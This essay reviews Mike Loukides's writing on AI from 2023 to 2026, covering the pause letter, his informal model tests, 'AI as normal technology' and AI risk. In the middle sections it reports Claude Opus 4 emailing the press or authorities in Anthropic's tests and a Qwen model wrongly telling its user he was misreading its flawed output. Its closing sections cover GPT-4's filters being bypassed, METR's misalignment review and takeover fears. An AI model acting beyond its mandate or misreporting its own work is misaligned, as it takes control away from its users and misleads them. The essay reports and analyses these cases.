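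Loukides responded on 9 May in *Pause AI?*, published by O'Reilly. He writes that if AI really threatens to destroy humanity, a six-month pause is "a weak and ineffective preventive". He accuses the institute of caring more about Mars colonies and paper clips than about discrimination in housing or bail decisions. His first concern is accountability. When police jail someone because of a false facial recognition match, he wants a quick way to find the error, free the person, correct the record and penalize those responsible for the model. He wants the penalty to be too heavy for a company to treat as a cost of doing business. He also wants developers to document their training data, audit their systems for bias and keep monitoring them after release.

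He is horrified by reports of police systems with "false positive rates over 90%". The figure probably means that over 90% of the alerts were wrong, which can happen even with a fairly accurate system. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, ten of whom the police want. If it catches nine of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, about 100 of its 109 alerts will be false. Better software reduces false alerts, but the police will still stop innocent people, so his demand for redress applies even when the technology is good.

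His treatment of the long-term fears is much weaker. He claims that "we already know how to solve most of those long-term issues", because AI systems that incorporate human values won't turn the world into paper clips. That is true almost by definition, but the difficulty is building such systems. In March he had reported that someone got around GPT-4's content filters in less than 48 hours. He also writes that he can't imagine an "intelligent" system choosing to make paper clips, although in 2019 he had described corporations that damage the planet without being intelligent at all.

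The case for a pause begins with that difficulty. If engineers can't yet make a model reliably pursue the aims they intend, each more capable model makes a failure more harmful before anyone has learned to prevent it. Slowing down gives research on control a chance to catch up. The blog Planned Obsolescence makes a version of this argument that does not depend on AGI being close. Its author thinks developers who expect a world-changing system within three to five years are fairly likely to be wrong, though she isn't sure, and she finds fifteen or twenty years much more believable. She would slow development immediately and further later, and above all would stop before anyone trained a model able to make humans obsolete.

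On this view, if the pause is too short, that is a reason to ask for a longer one. In *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter*, O'Callahan (2023), a programmer at Google, agrees that the pause would not solve every problem and isn't confident that it will happen. He signed because he thought the proposed steps were very likely to help, and he denies wanting to build hype around language models. Loukides had wondered whether the signers wanted to whip up hysteria, or to buy time for "certain bad actors" to build an "anti-woke" AI. The second suspicion fits Musk fairly well, since he announced his own AI company that July. But this is little evidence about the other signers' motives, and a bad motive would not make the argument for a pause wrong.

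The accusation that the letter diverted attention from present harms is only partly fair. The signers also called for audits of AI systems and liability for AI-caused harm, both of which Loukides also demands. The blogger thezvi's *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* criticizes the letter for conflating existential risk with nearer safety problems. A person could also support a slowdown without believing in superintelligence. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* points to events of that spring: technology companies were cutting their AI ethics teams, someone had leaked a Meta model onto the message board 4chan, and OpenAI had begun connecting GPT-4 to outside services.

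Loukides's better objection is that a pause would help bad actors "to catch up or get ahead". The signers wanted to stop only training beyond GPT-4, so any company behind OpenAI, careful or not, could have used the six months to close the gap. This seems to conflict with his complaint that the pause would be ineffective, but both could be true if it held back only the companies that complied. He was also suspicious of regulation, and expected American legislators to grandstand at best and, at worst, to pass laws that harmed women and minorities.

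Walker (2024), in *Deprogramming Implicit Bias*, shares Loukides's view that a moratorium would do little about the structural problems in how companies develop AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, instead questioned the danger itself. He can imagine GPT-5 leading to ruin, but he can just as easily imagine it helping to save the world from human stupidity, and he doesn't see why ruin is vastly more likely. Loukides never argued about probabilities in this way. Seven months after the letter there had been no moratorium, according to Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023), so events had not settled the matter.

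### Strawberries, marketing and the will to believe

O'Reilly published Loukides's angriest reply to these fears, "Strawberry Fields Forever", on 30 November 2023, after OpenAI's board had fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. In Musk's version of the paper-clip story, an AI system covers the Earth with strawberry fields. The story reminded Loukides of a friend from graduate school whose father grew strawberries in what became Silicon Valley. The father lost his farm when the government interned him with other Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and he later killed himself. A real estate investor ended up with the land, which became a parking lot.

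Loukides concludes that fears of AI are "really fears of ourselves", as he had also suggested in the March guide. He dismisses Musk and Bostrom as promoters of "AI-doomerism cults" and says the world needs better humans than Musk and, he fears, Altman. The story shows that people can ruin lives without advanced technology, but it doesn't show that machines are safe. If people like these can't be trusted, that is a reason to worry about what they build. In May he had expected fairer AI systems to take care of the long-term dangers, but in November he says the solution won't come through technology.

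He usually criticizes the laboratories for their marketing. He calls the belief that more parameters are always better a good story for marketers, and in 2024 he joked that Google's marketing department had never thought to describe one of its models as trained in "reasoning". He had already criticized the press in the July 2022 essay on image generators, where he blamed a "very human will to believe" for articles that credited the software with creativity. He rarely mentions AI investors in these essays, although much of the hype in those years was aimed at them.

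### Sonnets, primes and proofs

By 2024 many users were complaining that the models had become worse. Steven Vaughan-Nichols called their answers "annoying and obnoxiously wrong" in a Computerworld column reported by Futurism. In "The AI Blues", which O'Reilly published on 10 September, Loukides discusses a Computerworld article that made this complaint. He guesses that developers had tuned their models for business customers, and argues that reducing errors also removes some of the surprising answers people used to enjoy. But he thinks the main change was in the users, who had stopped being amazed. Simon Willison had reached a similar conclusion in July 2023. He also complained that companies changed their models without release notes, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the models had become worse (Willison 2023).

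Since the early days, Loukides had tested most new models himself with the same two tasks. One was to write a Petrarchan sonnet, which has a different rhyme scheme from a Shakespearean one. At first, the models could describe the form but not write in it, even when the prompt spelled out the rhymes. They began to succeed around the time Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. He then tried two harder forms, the sestina and the villanelle, and the models managed those too.

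The other task was to write a Python program for the Miller-Rabin test, a quick check for whether a large number is prime. To test an odd number $n$, the program writes $n-1$ as $2^s d$ with $d$ odd, picks a number $a$, and finds the remainder of $a^d$ after division by $n$. It then squares the result up to $s-1$ times, taking the remainder each time. If $n$ is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is $n-1$. For $n=21$ and $a=2$, the remainders are 11 and 16, so 21 is not prime. GPT-3's program ran without errors but reported that numbers like 21 were prime. The test can miss a composite number for some choices of $a$, but any $a$ from 2 to 19 shows that 21 is not prime, so the code was wrong. By September 2024 the models were getting the program right.

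These tests are informal, but using the same ones for years made them more informative than a first impression. Their results are also evidence against the complaint that models had declined. Loukides still writes that the models "aren't 'intelligent' as such" and, until people know otherwise, are just predicting what comes next.

Three months later he tested whether they could reason. Loukides (2024), in *Generative Logic*, compares Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and OpenAI's o1-preview, which their developers had trained for reasoning, with Google's Gemma-2-27B, which as far as he knew had no such training. He asked for a proof that if all the digits of a prime number are 1, the number of digits must also be prime. All three gave a correct proof. The idea is that a composite number of digits makes the number easy to factor. If there are $ab$ digits, with $a$ and $b$ both greater than 1, then

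$$\underbrace{11\cdots1}_{ab} = \underbrace{11\cdots1}_{a} \times \left(1 + 10^{a} + \cdots + 10^{a(b-1)}\right)$$

so that 111,111, for example, is 111 × 1,001. Loukides then asked whether the proof works in bases other than 10. QwQ correctly proved that it does, and he thought this version was less likely to appear in textbooks. In base 2, however, the numbers written entirely with ones are the Mersenne numbers, $2^n - 1$, and the same proof for them is standard textbook material. The models may therefore have adapted a proof they had seen many times. Gemma's success also means that the exercise could not show what reasoning training had added. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* offers better evidence on that point: o1-preview solved every text-based reasoning problem its author set, after nine months in which he had found only incremental improvements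 on GPT-4.

Loukides says that one successful trial proves nothing general, but he admits that he was wrong to expect logic to be harder to teach a model than language: "My intuition was wrong." He now thinks that a proof consists of patterns, such as the contrapositive (if A implies B, then not-B implies not-A), and that assembling them isn't fundamentally different from assembling words into sentences. He suggests that earlier models failed at Petrarchan sonnets because developers had trained them only on words. But he also says that models learned to write the sonnets around the time of Claude 3, which was several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

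Language models have since gone much further than his tests, proving theorems that no mathematician had proved, and an exercise like his no longer separates the best models from the rest. These proofs also make it hard to defend the word "just" in his September description of the models. If predicting the next step can produce a valid new proof, we can't infer the limits of a system's abilities from the fact that it works by prediction.

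## 2025 and 2026: from "skeptic" to "nonbeliever"

By mid-2025 Loukides had largely stopped arguing that AI systems were bad at things. In "Normal Technology at Scale", which O'Reilly published on 10 June, he writes that "AI is better at most things than most people". This comes close to granting that AGI exists, if AGI means a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, but Loukides doesn't see it that way because he considers the terms AGI and superintelligence "ill-defined and next to useless". His case now depended more on whether AI systems could want to do things, and on how quickly the rest of the world would adopt them, than on what they could do.

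### AI as normal technology

Loukides was responding to "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" isn't meant to belittle AI. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They are now expanding the essay into a book, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

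They distinguish between inventing a better model, building a product on it, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. A laboratory can speed up invention a great deal without speeding up the other two. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the illness from the treatment.

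Loukides says he is "substantially in agreement". He adds that manufacturers have already automated heavily and would need a lot of money and time to upgrade, and that nobody rebuilds factories, farms or railways overnight.

The comparison with electricity is weakened by the fact that AI often reaches people through software they already use. Narayanan told Tim O'Reilly, in an interview on the O'Reilly site, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users had used reasoning models on a given day. He took this as proof that habits change more slowly than technology. But when OpenAI's Sam Altman gave those figures in August 2025, he also said that the shares had risen to 7% and 24% since the release of GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically. Much of the delay had come from a menu that few people opened. Changing how a hospital works takes far longer than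 changing a menu, so the argument is stronger for medicine than for office work.

### The volition argument

Loukides also claims that AI can't want things, a claim that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on. He asks what it means in practice for AI to be better than people if it can't "recognize the existence of a problem that needs a solution" and want to solve it. A program may beat him at chess, but it "can't want to play chess, nor can it enjoy a good game." In 2018 he allowed that this obstacle might exist only in his imagination. Now he states it as a fact, without offering a new argument.

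He treats noticing a problem and wanting to solve it as if they went together. An observer can test whether a system notices problems, but wanting and enjoying, as he means them, are experiences, and there is no agreed way to detect those in a machine. If a system lacks only the experiences, its owner can make up for much of that with a standing instruction, such as to find and repair faults in a program.

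Some evidence about noticing already existed when he wrote. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests in which its model Claude Opus 4 came across evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user. Testers had told it to take initiative but had not asked it to look for wrongdoing, and it sometimes emailed the press or the authorities. Loukides seems to have taken an interest in such cases, judging by the title of "Whistle-Blowing Models", which O'Reilly published on 8 July.

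A harder test came in October 2026, when Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition offers three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ choices to try, and many computer scientists believed that every method must take exponential time in the worst case. The paper's algorithm runs in $2^{o(n)}$ time, which means the exponent grows more slowly than $n$.

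Nobody has shown that the model wanted to find the algorithm, and the algorithm works either way. Loukides could fairly reply that the model didn't have to discover that 3-SAT mattered, since computer scientists had been saying so for decades, but this reply narrows his claim considerably. A long proof involves many smaller problems that nobody listed in advance, and the model must have recognized those.

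*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, supports the narrower claim. Epoch's staff gave six recent models tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. These results suggest that models are still much better at solving a problem someone has chosen than at judging what is important. But the models seem to be short of judgment rather than desire, and wanting a discovery more doesn't improve a researcher's judgment.

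Loukides uses the argument better when he turns to what people should do. He regrets that music became a profession, because in the 19th century most people would have been embarrassed if they couldn't sing. He wants people to make music together with AI's help instead of leaving it to AI or the music industry. Enjoyment gives people a reason to keep singing and playing chess however good machines become, whether or not machines can enjoy anything.

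### Target and the risks of scale

In the most original part of the June essay, Loukides discusses scale, meaning how many people institutions can act on and how quickly, not the size of models. An employer used to reject qualified women or minority applicants one at a time, but software can now reject them all at once.

His main example is the American retailer Target. In his account, the company analyzed a teenager's purchases, worked out that she was pregnant and sent advertisements aimed at pregnant women to her home, which revealed the pregnancy to her parents. Loukides dates this to the early 2000s, but the story became famous through a 2012 *New York Times Magazine* article by Charles Duhigg, who heard it from an employee. One correct guess doesn't show that the system was accurate, but Loukides is more concerned that Target could do the same to every customer, and that a state attorney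 general could subpoena such data where abortion is illegal.

He argues that economics made this possible more than technology did. In the 1980s companies already had mainframes, statistics and miles of magnetic tape, but thousands of independent shops held the sales records. A local pharmacist might have noticed one girl's purchases. National chains then replaced the local pharmacists (the last one in his town disappeared in 1996), which put the records of millions of customers in a few places.

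Scale can also take away the second chances that applicants get from applying to different employers, a harm Loukides doesn't spell out. Suppose that each of ten employers wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. If they all buy the same software and it makes the same mistake every time, the chance is 30%. Human prejudices aren't independent either, though, and one faulty program is easier to inspect and correct than ten hiring managers. That makes the audits Loukides called for in 2023 more valuable.

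### The Tower of Hanoi

Seven weeks later Loukides tried a reasoning model on a puzzle he had solved in college. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest of $n$ disks, the player first has to move the other $n-1$ to the spare peg, and must later move them all again to put them back on top. The smallest number of moves is therefore

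$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \quad M(1) = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad M(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

Ten disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767.

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had used this puzzle in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), along with puzzles about jumping checkers, crossing a river and rearranging blocks. They could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces, and a simulator checked every move. They compared reasoning models with similar models that did not reason, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on and off. The non-reasoning versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle hardly helped.

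The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came from Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude as a co-author and began it partly as a joke. He pointed out that Apple had marked models down for failing some river puzzles that had no solution. He also argued that the full list of moves for a large tower would exceed the limit on answer length. When he asked models for a program that would solve a tower of 15 disks, they did well.

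Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, but length explains only some of the failures with Hanoi. At roughly ten tokens a move, the solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens. Apple allowed 64,000, and models were already failing at ten disks. Accumulated error is a more likely cause. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, it solves a puzzle with $n$ disks perfectly with probability $p^{2^n-1}$. For $p = 0.999$, that is about 36% with ten disks and practically zero with 15, so accuracy can collapse even if the error rate per move stays constant. This doesn't explain why Claude went wrong within a few moves on a river puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that its training data contained fewer examples of that puzzle.

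"Hanoi Turned Upside Down", which O'Reilly published on 30 July, describes Loukides's trial of Qwen3-30B, an Alibaba model small enough to run on his laptop. Qwen wrote a Python program that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle perfectly, but when he asked for an animation, it showed the large disks on top of the small ones. The moves were still correct, because the program had inverted both the tower and the rule that no disk may sit on a smaller one. This probably happened because the graphics library, tkinter, measures height from the top of the window. When Loukides asked Qwen to fix the picture, it eventually replied that he must be looking at it the wrong way. He treats this as a joke about arrogant programmers, but it is a serious failure, because his approach to AI relies on users to catch mistakes.

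Loukides had expected Qwen to succeed, since solutions to the puzzle are all over the internet. He doesn't care whether a model looks up an answer as long as the answer is correct. People also find a method, check it and use it. He would never write out 32,767 moves by hand. He also mentions a test in which OpenAI's o3 failed to solve a chess problem by Paul Morphy, found the answer online and explained why it was right.

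This is a good defense of the models as tools, and it resembles Lawsen's point about programs. But Apple's researchers were testing what a model can do when there is no answer to look up. The 3-SAT result is much better evidence on that question, because the published literature would have given good reason to think that no such algorithm existed.

### Why a "nonbeliever"

Loukides ends the Hanoi essay by denying that he has joined "the cult of AGI". He says he isn't a skeptic either, writing, "I'm a nonbeliever, and that's different." As in 2022, his reason is that nobody can discuss general intelligence meaningfully without defining intelligence. He doubts that "AGI is coming" is a claim anyone can assess, whereas a skeptic thinks the claim makes sense but doubts the evidence. He can therefore call AI "the greatest engineering project of the 21st century" and criticize detractors who ignore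 its usefulness without moving closer to belief in AGI.

A drawback of this position is that if no achievement could count as evidence for AGI, no failure can count as evidence against it, so Apple's results are as irrelevant to his view as the 3-SAT algorithm. Others have made the same complaint but reached a different conclusion. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist Sloan (2026) objects that the competing definitions depend on words with competing definitions of their own, but still declares that AGI has arrived.

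Loukides also attacks measuring intelligence with benchmarks, "as if 'intelligence' could be represented by a number". In 2022 he had praised computer scientists for working against well-defined benchmarks. The two remarks are compatible if a benchmark can measure how well a system does one job but not its general intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection that applies even to single jobs. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests memorized law, which suits a language model, much more than practical skills. Epoch AI's trial supports their objection. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on its index of benchmarks, but on the hand-graded work Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points more. Loukides's 2022 confidence in benchmarks now looks excessive even for the narrow purpose he had in mind.

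### Scenarios and token bills

His next major statement was "What If? AI in 2026 and Beyond", an essay he wrote with Tim O'Reilly and O'Reilly Media published on 8 December 2025. They describe two scenarios: one in which AGI is an "economic singularity" that takes over most cognitive work within the decade, and one in which AI is a normal technology. They expect "something in between", perhaps "something like AGI for coding, text, and video" with slower progress in physical tasks and complex reasoning.

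The essay fits badly with Loukides's claim to be a nonbeliever. He and O'Reilly write that if AI is achieving general intelligence, it should "succeed across multiple domains", including ones far from its developers' expertise. That is a usable test for general intelligence, which Loukides had called meaningless about four months earlier. The phrase "AGI for coding" is also strange, since an ability confined to a few fields isn't general. O'Reilly may have written those lines, or Loukides may have accepted the debate's vocabulary in order to take part in it. Complex reasoning turned out to be a poor example of slow progress, at least in mathematics.

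In 2026 he wrote mostly about work. The titles O'Reilly lists for him that year, up to August, include "Burnout and Cognitive Debt" and "Beyond Code Review", and none mentions AGI. Two pieces from May credit Claude as co-author. Other people wrote the articles on AI safety and on slowing AI development that O'Reilly ran in September. Loukides was still compiling O'Reilly's monthly trends list on 1 December.

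"The End of Tokenmaxxing", which O'Reilly published on 30 June 2026, criticizes a newer kind of hype, the practice of using as many tokens as possible to look productive. Loukides says "Good riddance" and gives accountants the credit for ending it. GitHub had replaced unlimited use of Copilot with credits worth a cent each. Meanwhile, reasoning models and agents (models that use tools in a loop) had multiplied the tokens used per request, by his estimate by a factor of hundreds. He recommends sending easy requests to small models, some of which run on a laptop. A month later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (2026) described the same retreat.

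In a footnote, Loukides rejects the "strange claim" that tokens have become up to 98% cheaper, because "a token is a token". But customers pay to get a task done. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A company's bill can still rise if its agents do far more work, so both accounts may be accurate. The cost of a finished task matters more for how far AI will spread.

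### Adoption and risk in late 2026

The available figures mostly support Loukides's view of adoption. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In June 2025, when Loukides was writing, a little over 9% of American businesses were using AI to produce goods or services, according to the Census Bureau's regular survey. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported that output per hour had risen 2.1% from a year before, at the low end of the range of annual increases over the past two years. If AI had already transformed most jobs, the increase should have been larger, although productivity gains also lagged behind the spread of electric power.

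One sign that Loukides and O'Reilly associated with a singularity, a fall in labor's share of the economy, has appeared faintly. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, and the *International Business Times* (December 2026) reported that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the share had been declining for decades before ChatGPT, so AI may have had little to do with it.

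His claims about risk are harder to defend. In the June essay he says that apocalyptic fears have "more to do with science fiction than reality", and that anyone who notices an AI making paper clips should pull the plug. Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful. They discuss misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend), accidents, misuse and arms races, and recommend making society more resilient to catastrophes. They describe their forecast as a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A reader can accept that forecast and still prepare for something worse.

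In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. So Loukides may have been right that disaster wasn't close, but that wouldn't make the danger imaginary. METR (November 2026) also estimated that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Task length doesn't measure danger, but limited ability is a poor reason to expect the risk to stay low when ability is growing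 this fast.

Informed people disagree widely about what comes next. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover by AI systems is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. The podcaster Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more, but now expects it by 2030. Newport (2026) is more skeptical, writing in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that "We have no idea how to create such machines" and that scaling language models won't be nearly enough. The 3-SAT result weakens his case somewhat because it shows that a model can supply a major technical idea, though finding an algorithm is different from designing a better AI system.

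The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates where AI is heading from how fast it is moving. Loukides's evidence is almost all about speed. Slow factories and cautious hospitals may delay AI's economic effects by decades, but they don't make a capable model safe inside the company that built it. Loukides's own argument about scale gives him a reason to worry, because a hidden fault in one model is present in every copy. Pulling the plug also depends on someone noticing the fault in time, which METR doubted would happen.
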